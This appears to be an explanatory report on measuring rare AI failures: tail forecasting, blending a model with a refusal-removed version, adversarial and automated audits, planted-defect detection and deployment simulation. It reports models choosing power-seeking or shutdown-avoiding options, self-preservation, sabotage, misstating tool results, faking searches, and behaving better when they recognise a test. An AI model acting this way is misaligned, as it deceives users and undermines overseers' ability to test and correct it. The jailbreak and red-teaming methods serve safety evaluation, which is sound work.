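Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues concerned dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of 19 questions, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. The fixed sentence contained a key fact, such as an ingredient, and the researchers discarded prompts that revealed that fact. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

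They also studied misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and asked the model 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The failure probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

Each forecast used a small test set and was compared with the result from a much larger one. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

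| Behaviour | Measure | Error, fitted tail | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For dangerous substances, the forecasts of worst-query risk used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger test sets gave better forecasts, and 86 percent of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34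 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

The errors for misaligned choices are tiny partly because, on some questions, some test prompts had already made the misaligned option likely. On questions where no test prompt had raised that option's probability above one half, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in deployment would equal the highest in the test set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When the highest probability was below one half in the test set but above it in deployment, the forecast was above one half 75 percent of the time.

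The forecasts were less useful for deciding how to spend a testing budget. The task was to choose between many prompts written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one, to find the riskiest prompt. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more common winner. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

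None of these deployments was more than about 1,000 times larger than its test set, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. They expect the method to work over longer ranges, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source.

### New paraphrases and real users

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk on unseen prompts without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

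1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 percent of test prompts exceed the threshold, for example, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. The study used importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities for 7,725 prompts (25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests). It calculated F from 30 percent of the prompts, and the formula predicted the risk on the remaining 70 percent well.

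These estimates cover harmful replies in general, which is an improvement on the probability of one fixed sentence. But the forecasting task was easier. The individual paraphrases appear to have been split at random. If so, almost every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in different words. The formula also can't forecast a prompt riskier than any in the test set, because F equals 1 above the highest observed probability.

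Forecasting has proved harder with prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the fitted-tail method to 85,601 prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The failure was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The paper tested eleven models, forecasting from 44 prompts to a range of deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the actual highest probability of such a reply was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

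A test set of 44 prompts is very small, but forecasts from larger ones can also be inaccurate. In a related experiment with one of these models, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for deployments that were always ten times the size of the test set. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000.

Some of the error is noise, because ten scores don't determine a line precisely. This noise also biases the forecast upward. When the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast is as high as the riskiest score one would expect from a deployment 4.6 times as large. The bias overestimates risk, and a different way of fitting the line can remove it. Curvature in the tail also causes error. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line beyond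 the test set, and too high if they level off.

### Blending a model with a less safe version

Jones and colleagues extend a pattern across prompts. Logit Path Extrapolation, the method that Pernice and Aranguri tested on Qwen 3 4B, keeps the prompt fixed and extends a pattern across models. It blends the two models' next-token scores, called logits:

blended logit = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

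At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe version, which in the test was Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed. Both models score the possible next tokens, one is chosen using the blended scores, and the process repeats.

For each request, they started close to the original model, at α = 0.95, and lowered α in steps of 0.05. They drew ten responses at each step and continued until at least half complied. They then raised α back towards the original model, drawing up to 100 responses per step, and stopped when none complied. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extended it to α = 1.

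Suppose they draw 100 responses at each step and see the following (the numbers are invented):

| α | Compliant responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 |
| 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0 |

The fitted line gives the original model a compliance rate of about one in 340,000. If three responses instead of one had complied at α = 0.65, the estimate would have been about one in 16,000. Those two extra responses, out of several hundred, would have raised the estimate more than 20-fold because the line is extrapolated over a much longer distance than the data cover.

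The method's 30-fold saving over plain sampling was measured on separating requests that the original model answers very rarely from those it never answered, a task that tolerates errors of this size. Pernice and Aranguri used the HarmBench requests that the model hadn't answered in 100 tries. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request that the model answered within 100,000 tries than to a randomly chosen one that it didn't.

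Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave that score unchanged, so the result shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that each probability is accurate. Plain sampling is also at a disadvantage in this task, because it can't rank a request above one that never fails until at least one sample for that request fails.

A tester could still use the sorting to decide which requests to test with 100,000 plain samples. The method can also run on a whole testing procedure instead of a single request, as long as the outcome is pass or fail. It requires access to both models' logits.

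### When rare failures have a different cause

Both methods assume that rare failures follow the same pattern as common ones. A commenter on Logit Path Extrapolation objected that the less safe version may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The original model produces "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often produces "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon." Blends of the two then produce mostly "numbskull." Extrapolating from them gives an estimate of one insult in a million replies, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

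Nothing in the data would look wrong, since the points could lie on a straight line. Importance sampling with the same less safe version would usually miss the buffoons too. The commenter suggested limiting how far the blend can raise any token's probability above the original model's. A less safe version trained under such a limit would gain more by raising the probability of "buffoon," which the original model already produces more often. Neither the commenter nor Pernice and Aranguri reported testing this idea.

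The same problem arises across prompts. In the invented example with 1,000 test prompts, suppose that one prompt in 100,000 is in a language that the developer's safety training left out, and that the model fails half the time on such prompts. The test set has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts and lie on the same line as before.

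| Forecast for a million prompts | From the fitted line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 2 |
| Share of prompts with a failure probability above 10% | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

The forecasts are too low by a factor of about 6,000 for the worst-query risk and about 20 million for the behaviour frequency. A million prompts would include about ten in the neglected language, and about five of those ten would produce a failure.

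### Checking the fit

A tester can detect some bad fits by holding back data. With 1,000 test prompts, the tester can fit the line to 100 and check whether it predicts the highest scores among the other 900. This check reveals a curve that begins within the range of the test, but not one that begins beyond it. Repeating the forecast with different random subsets shows how much it depends on a few prompts.

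Another check is to fit a different kind of tail, such as the generalised Pareto distribution, which can represent tails heavier than a straight line implies and tails with an upper limit. If it gives a very different forecast, the data don't settle the question. Even if the two forecasts agree, both may be wrong, because they use the same scores.

None of these checks can reveal a kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that neither fitting the line to more of the scores nor changing the form of the tail makes any difference in that case. Correcting the forecast by its past errors removes only the predictable part of the error. The tester would need about 300,000 random prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including one in the neglected language. A few prompts in that language would expose the problem if someone thought to test languages separately.

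For blended models, the tester can read the compliant responses at each value of α. If their wording or approach changes as the blend gets closer to the original, a single straight line may not fit all the blends. A second less safe version, built by retraining instead of removing the refusal direction, could expose a failure that the first version rarely produces, but neither version would reveal a failure that only the original model has.

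Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring failure probabilities after release. Developers can then compare the highest ones with the forecast and refit the line. These measurements would also cover new kinds of prompts as they arrive, though the warning could come too late for a catastrophic failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than six. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies, turning many into strings of asterisks. A gentler version left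 ordinary replies almost unaffected and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires examples of the rare prompts, so it offers little protection against kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

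## What does adversarial search find, and what can it not show?

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a model fail, even if those inputs rarely occur in use. It can find a failure thousands of times faster than random testing, but its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless testers know how often the same search finds defects that do exist.

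Adversarial search is a form of optimisation. Each input x has a probability f(x) of producing a failure, and the searcher looks for an input that makes f(x) as high as possible. The searcher doesn't know f(x) in advance, so it tries an input, examines the result and uses that result to choose the next input. The searcher may be a person, a program or another language model.

### Crashing cars and falling robots

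Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much faster adversarial search can be. They tested two kinds of agent, programs that had learned to act by trial and error in a simulator. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. The tester could choose the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the humanoid.

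A search needs failures to learn from, but a fully trained humanoid agent typically fell only once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Their search drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. The table shows how much testing it typically took to find one failure, as the median of five agents.

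| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 runs (2.7 hours) | 5 runs (1.1 minutes) | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 runs (77 hours) | 33 runs (6 minutes) | 3,100-fold |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, which reduces the time savings to 27-fold and 61-fold. A random tester would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, which is more runs than the agent's entire training took.

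The search used only starting conditions that the reference distribution could produce, so every failure it found could also happen in ordinary operation. It relied on the finished agents failing in ways related to their earlier failures. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, typically needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five agents, although some existed. An agent can learn to handle the positions it trained on and still fall from others.

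### Language models as searchers

A prompt can be any text, so most recent searches use a second language model to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first train a model to guess which prompt led to a given response. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding prompts that make the target behaviour more likely.

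Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has used agents of this kind on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents write realistic, plain-language prompts and have found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

Anthropic released a more general tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript. In the first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 instructions, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

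Petri also found cases where models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for. Researchers then varied the scenario and found that models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

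Petri is exploratory, whereas its companion tool, Bloom, measures one chosen behaviour. One model invents many scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, another plays them out, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) measured this rate for 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, using sets of 100 conversations.

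Nobody knows how common these behaviours are, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom on models they instructed to behave oddly. For nine of ten quirks, the models scored clearly higher with the instruction than without it. The exception was self-promotion, which the models showed about as often without the instruction.

The results depend on the searcher as well as the model being tested. Bloom barely detected a quirk when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, though the quirk was obvious when other models did. The choice of tool can make an even larger difference. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a harm score of 13 under Petri and 82 under ANCHOR's own auditor. An auditor's success can also depend on the background material it receives (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026).

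### What a found failure proves

A single failure proves that a model can fail in that way, so Anthropic considers individual failures found by Petri worth investigating whatever the average scores are. But the proof depends on the grader being right, and search tends to find the grader's mistakes too. If the grader marks a harmless response as harmful, the prompt counts as a success and the search continues toward similar prompts.

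A genuine failure may still be irrelevant to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, similarly object that methods that optimise a prompt's wording tend to produce text that real users are unlikely to write. Their method instead searches for categories of user queries that lead a model to break its developer's rules for its character. These categories are broad enough that real users will probably send some of the queries in them.

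Automated audits also have a problem with realism, because the auditor has to invent everything. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. For that version, researchers rewrote the scenarios and added a second model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47 percent.

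The changes also made opportunities to misbehave harder to notice, and some models overlooked them. A fall in misbehaviour between versions of the test could therefore mean only that the models noticed fewer opportunities. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to make audits more realistic by starting from the transcript of an actual session, which the auditor then continues for several turns.

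### Failed searches and planted defects

A search that finds nothing puts no upper limit on the failure probability. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts aren't random draws from the reference distribution, and 3,000 of them may all fall in the same small region. Jones and colleagues give two reasons why optimisation misses failures. It may vary the wrong kind of input, or it may settle on an input that is worse than similar inputs but far from the worst overall. An example of the first is a search limited to single messages, which can't find a defect that appears only after a long conversation.

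To interpret a failed search, testers need its detection rate, the probability that it finds a defect of a given kind when one exists. They can estimate this by training defects into some models, mixing in normal models, and giving them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The auditors should have the same tools and time as in a real audit. The share of planted defects they find estimates the detection rate, and the share of normal models they flag estimates the false-alarm rate.

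Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise of this kind, in which teams investigated a model without knowing what objective its trainers had hidden in it. A later paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

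These samples are small. If the true detection rate were only 37 percent, auditors would still catch all three defects 5 percent of the time, so 37 percent is the 95 percent lower confidence limit. For 7 out of 10, the lower limit is 39 percent. To show a detection rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence, auditors would have to find all of 59 independent planted defects.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. Finding all 56 would support a detection rate of nearly 95 percent if the models were independent. But models with the same behaviour may be easy or hard to catch for the same reason. If each behaviour is counted only once, a perfect result would support a detection rate of only 81 percent.

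With a detection rate, s, a tester can work out how much a clean audit should change their mind. If the tester's initial probability that the model has the defect is π, and the audit never flags a normal model, the probability after a clean audit is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Suppose π, the probability before the audit that the defect exists, is 20 percent. A clean audit lowers it to 13 percent if the detection rate is 39 percent, to 7 percent if the rate is 70 percent, and to about 1 percent if the rate is 95 percent. These probabilities don't measure how often the defect would cause a failure in use.

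The detection rate applies only to defects that resemble the planted ones. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence about detecting a model that hides its aims. The rate also depends on how often a defect appears. A search might find 90% of defects that appear in one conversation in 100, but only 10% of those that appear in one in 100,000 (invented figures). Testers would have to plant defects of both kinds to discover this difference, and a clean audit would then be evidence mainly against the more frequent kind.

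### When someone chooses the inputs

A search's success rate can be very different from the failure rate in use. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment, the guided search produced a fall about once in 33 runs, while the agent fell once in 110,000 under the reference distribution. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary." In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann says that Transluce's investigator agents don't show how likely the situations they find are in the real world.

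The case for adversarial search is strongest when someone is trying to cause harm, because that person chooses the input. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a chatbot give a working recipe for a nerve agent every time. At a million ordinary prompts a day, that prompt would come up about once every three years. But anyone who found it could use it immediately and post it online, so its frequency in past conversations would not predict the harm it could do.

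When a system faces attackers, the relevant risk is the worst failure they can cause with the time, skill and access they have. If testers find a dangerous prompt in an afternoon, attackers probably can too, and a low average failure rate won't stop them from using it. A trigger that no feasible search could discover is less of a worry, unless the person who planted it intends to use it.

The formula for plain sampling, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also connects the risk in ordinary use with the risk from an attacker, who can try a prompt with failure probability p as many as k times:

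| Failure probability of the prompt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |

An ordinary user sends a typical prompt once, while an attacker can repeat a prompt or look for one more likely to cause a failure. Uesato and colleagues show that a searcher who knew every input's failure probability would do best to repeat the input with the highest probability. If that probability is p, the searcher needs 1/p attempts on average to find a failure.

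Real attackers don't know these probabilities, but they can learn from each refusal and change the next prompt. The formula for aggregate risk still gives the chance of success, but the failure probability may rise with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to double that chance. By the 20th attempt, the chance of having succeeded at least once is 73 percent, compared with 0.002 percent for 20 repetitions of the first prompt. A failure probability measured on fixed prompts can therefore badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may adapt.

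### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often summarise a search by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack eventually obtained a harmful response. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They say a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

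Comparisons often break the first condition by giving methods different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and an established one on 31 percent. But the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established one had only one. If an attack succeeds on a request one time in 100, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98 percent, so repetition alone could explain much of the gap.

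Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20 percent under most settings. As the settings made responses more random, the failures spread over more requests, so a larger share of requests had at least one harmful response in 49. In an extreme case, a model might fail every time on 20 of 100 requests and never on the others. An attacker would then succeed on 20 percent of the requests, however many times they tried each one. If the model instead failed 20 percent of the time on every request, an attacker would still succeed on about 20 percent of the requests with one attempt at each, but on almost all of them with 49.

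Sending the same request many times can also work about as well as a sophisticated attack. A large study compared 17 attack methods, and the best succeeded on 88 percent of requests to one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the study's unaltered requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83 percent of the requests. They used a different grader, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the study's other methods scored below 60 percent.

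Some of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is no evidence that a model is unsafe.

Grading errors can make equally safe models appear to differ. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the grader classifies 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. The grader catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30 percent of its safe ones. For the second model, those figures are 76 and 16 percent. As a result, the measured attack success rates are 60 percent for the first model and 46 percent for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's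 accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, for each attack method.

Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend defining, before the test, what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the requests represent, and what resources the attacker has. The success rate then estimates how often an attacker with those resources would achieve those goals. They don't extend their criticism to studies that only collect examples of failures, which don't need these definitions.

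### Combining search with probability

Adversarial search can also help estimate how often failures occur, but this is much harder than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor as the basis for importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95 percent of the time, they needed 15,000 runs of the humanoid agent instead of 510,000, and 750 driving runs instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are far smaller than the 3,100-fold and 198-fold reductions for finding one failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

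The estimates were still useful for choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so a tester could only have chosen among them at random. Using importance sampling, the researchers quickly identified the weaker versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the random choice.

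Transluce's propensity bound combines the two approaches for language models. It is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show a described behaviour. Schwettmann explains that when a behaviour is rare, a searching agent gets almost no reward to learn from, so the method samples responses from a separate proposal model to give the agent a smoother reward.

Bounds of this kind rest on a general fact about logarithms. Suppose the proposal model, Q, writes only responses that show the behaviour, and P is the tested model. As in importance sampling, each response has a weight, w = P/Q, and the average weight can't exceed the prompt's failure probability, p. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

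log p ≥ average of log w

If half the responses have a weight of 1 in 1,000 and half have a weight of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The average weight is about 1 in 2,000, so the bound is cautious.

The searcher can use the bound as a score. If a change of wording raises it from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the searcher knows the change probably helped, whereas ordinary sampling would show no failures with either wording. But as with importance sampling, outsiders usually can't calculate the weights for a closed model, and a low bound may mean only that the proposal misses the harmful responses this model would give.

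The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so estimating the failure rate in use also requires knowing how often such prompts occur. Eshra and colleagues avoid this problem by searching in stages within a prompt distribution they construct. A developer with usage records could instead count how many conversations fall into the categories that Rahn and colleagues search for. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a category, and the model fails in a tenth of those, that category alone contributes one failure per million conversations. This is a lower limit on the total failure rate, since the search may have missed other categories.

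## Do test results predict failures in real use?

A test result describes how a model behaves on the tester's inputs, and the public will send different ones. OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast how often three of its models would misbehave in use, then compared the forecasts with the rates it later observed. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the later rate, but for the newest model they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same. The method can't measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For severe failures that nobody has seen, developers still rely mainly on argument.

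### Replaying real conversations

A company with millions of users can use last month's prompts as a stand-in for next month's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message.
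2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Grade the replies for known kinds. The share that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

This is plain sampling, with recent use as the reference distribution. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly, so the main results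 describe ordinary chat.

The researchers compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One was based on hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its published safety reports and release decisions, but they exist for only nine of the 20 categories. The other forecast was that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

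In the nine categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and the hard prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for about 84 percent of such changes.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The models' failure rate on those prompts was zero every time, and the resulting ties counted as misses. Without those cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The ties are still a weakness of the hard prompts. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in actual use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies (the first figure comes from only one or two cases), but the hard prompts showed no change because both models passed them all.

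### Against a forecast of no change

The simulation also gives a rate directly. Over 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the categories, since some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast of no change.

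The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The "no change" column gives the rate observed for GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | No change | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
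| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. At a million replies a day, a developer would have expected 17 cases and got 352. Assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Across the 20 categories, 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more worrying error in a safety test, and seven were too high.

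Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change. The data didn't support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of conversations and K is the number in which the behaviour occurred. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two forecasts were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66 percent of the time.

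For rare behaviour, the scoring rule's extra penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to how common the behaviour is. The forecast for untrue facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it added more to the simulation's penalty than the forecast for calculator hacking did. Without the untrue facts category, the simulation would have had the better score. A forecast 21 times too low for a one-in-a-million failure would add about 1/350 as much penalty as the error on calculator hacking. The scoring rule therefore gives rare failures very little weight, much as Fisher information about ability does.

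Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer. However, a no-change forecast is bound to do poorly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

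The simulation did better in the comparison with hard prompts. Its rates had a lower penalty in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, meaning a 4.7 percent probability of a result this favourable by chance. Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those gave a p-value of 0.13. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, still without seeing the outcomes, and the p-value fell to 0.006. They then found mistakes in the figures for both rival forecasts, and correcting them improved the rivals' scores.

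To find the source of the errors, they ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Because the inputs match, any gap between those replies and its behaviour in use must come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, and with a perfect one the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that differed from the live system. They have since fixed this, but they haven't yet reported forecasts for a new release of ChatGPT that would show how much the fix helped.

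### The detection floor

OpenAI's account of its own work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier models held about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour at that rate would appear about once per sample on average, and 37 percent of such samples wouldn't contain it at all.

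The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 percent. The search therefore rules out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about one in 35,000, or 29 cases a day at a million replies a day.

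Even that depends on the assumption about the search, which one piece of evidence supports. Calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their search on a simulation of that release and found that it would have caught the behaviour.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is far below either floor. Williams and colleagues say it would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million conversations, and the chance is about 10 percent. They suggest, but haven't tried, sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the skew, as importance sampling does.

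The gain would depend on knowing which conversations are most likely to contain failures. Suppose 90 percent of these one-in-ten-million failures occur in the 1 percent of conversations that concern dangerous biology. A million samples from that 1 percent would contain about nine failures. Each would be given a weight of one hundredth, because these conversations are 1 percent of the total, and the estimate would miss only the 10 percent of failures that occur elsewhere. If failures were no more common in those conversations than in others, the million samples would contain 0.1 failures on average, the same as with plain sampling.

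### When the inputs change

Williams and colleagues add that no such correction would help if a new model can do things that users didn't ask for in old conversations. For example, people who learn that a model can manage their bank account will start asking it to, but last month's conversations contain no such requests.

Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake once in a million ordinary conversations, but once in 1,000 when it has access to a payment account. If one conversation in 100,000 gives it such access, the overall rate is about 1.01 in a million. If a new feature then raises that share to 1 percent, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. A tester who had replayed a billion old conversations would know the old rate to within about 3 percent, but would still be wrong about the new one by a factor of 11. Replaying more old conversations would reduce the random error but would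 not correct this one, because the sample would still reflect the old mixture.

The tester could separately measure the failure rate in conversations with payment access and combine it with a guess at their new share. But a million old conversations would include only about ten such conversations, so the tester would have to write new ones, which may not resemble what people eventually ask.

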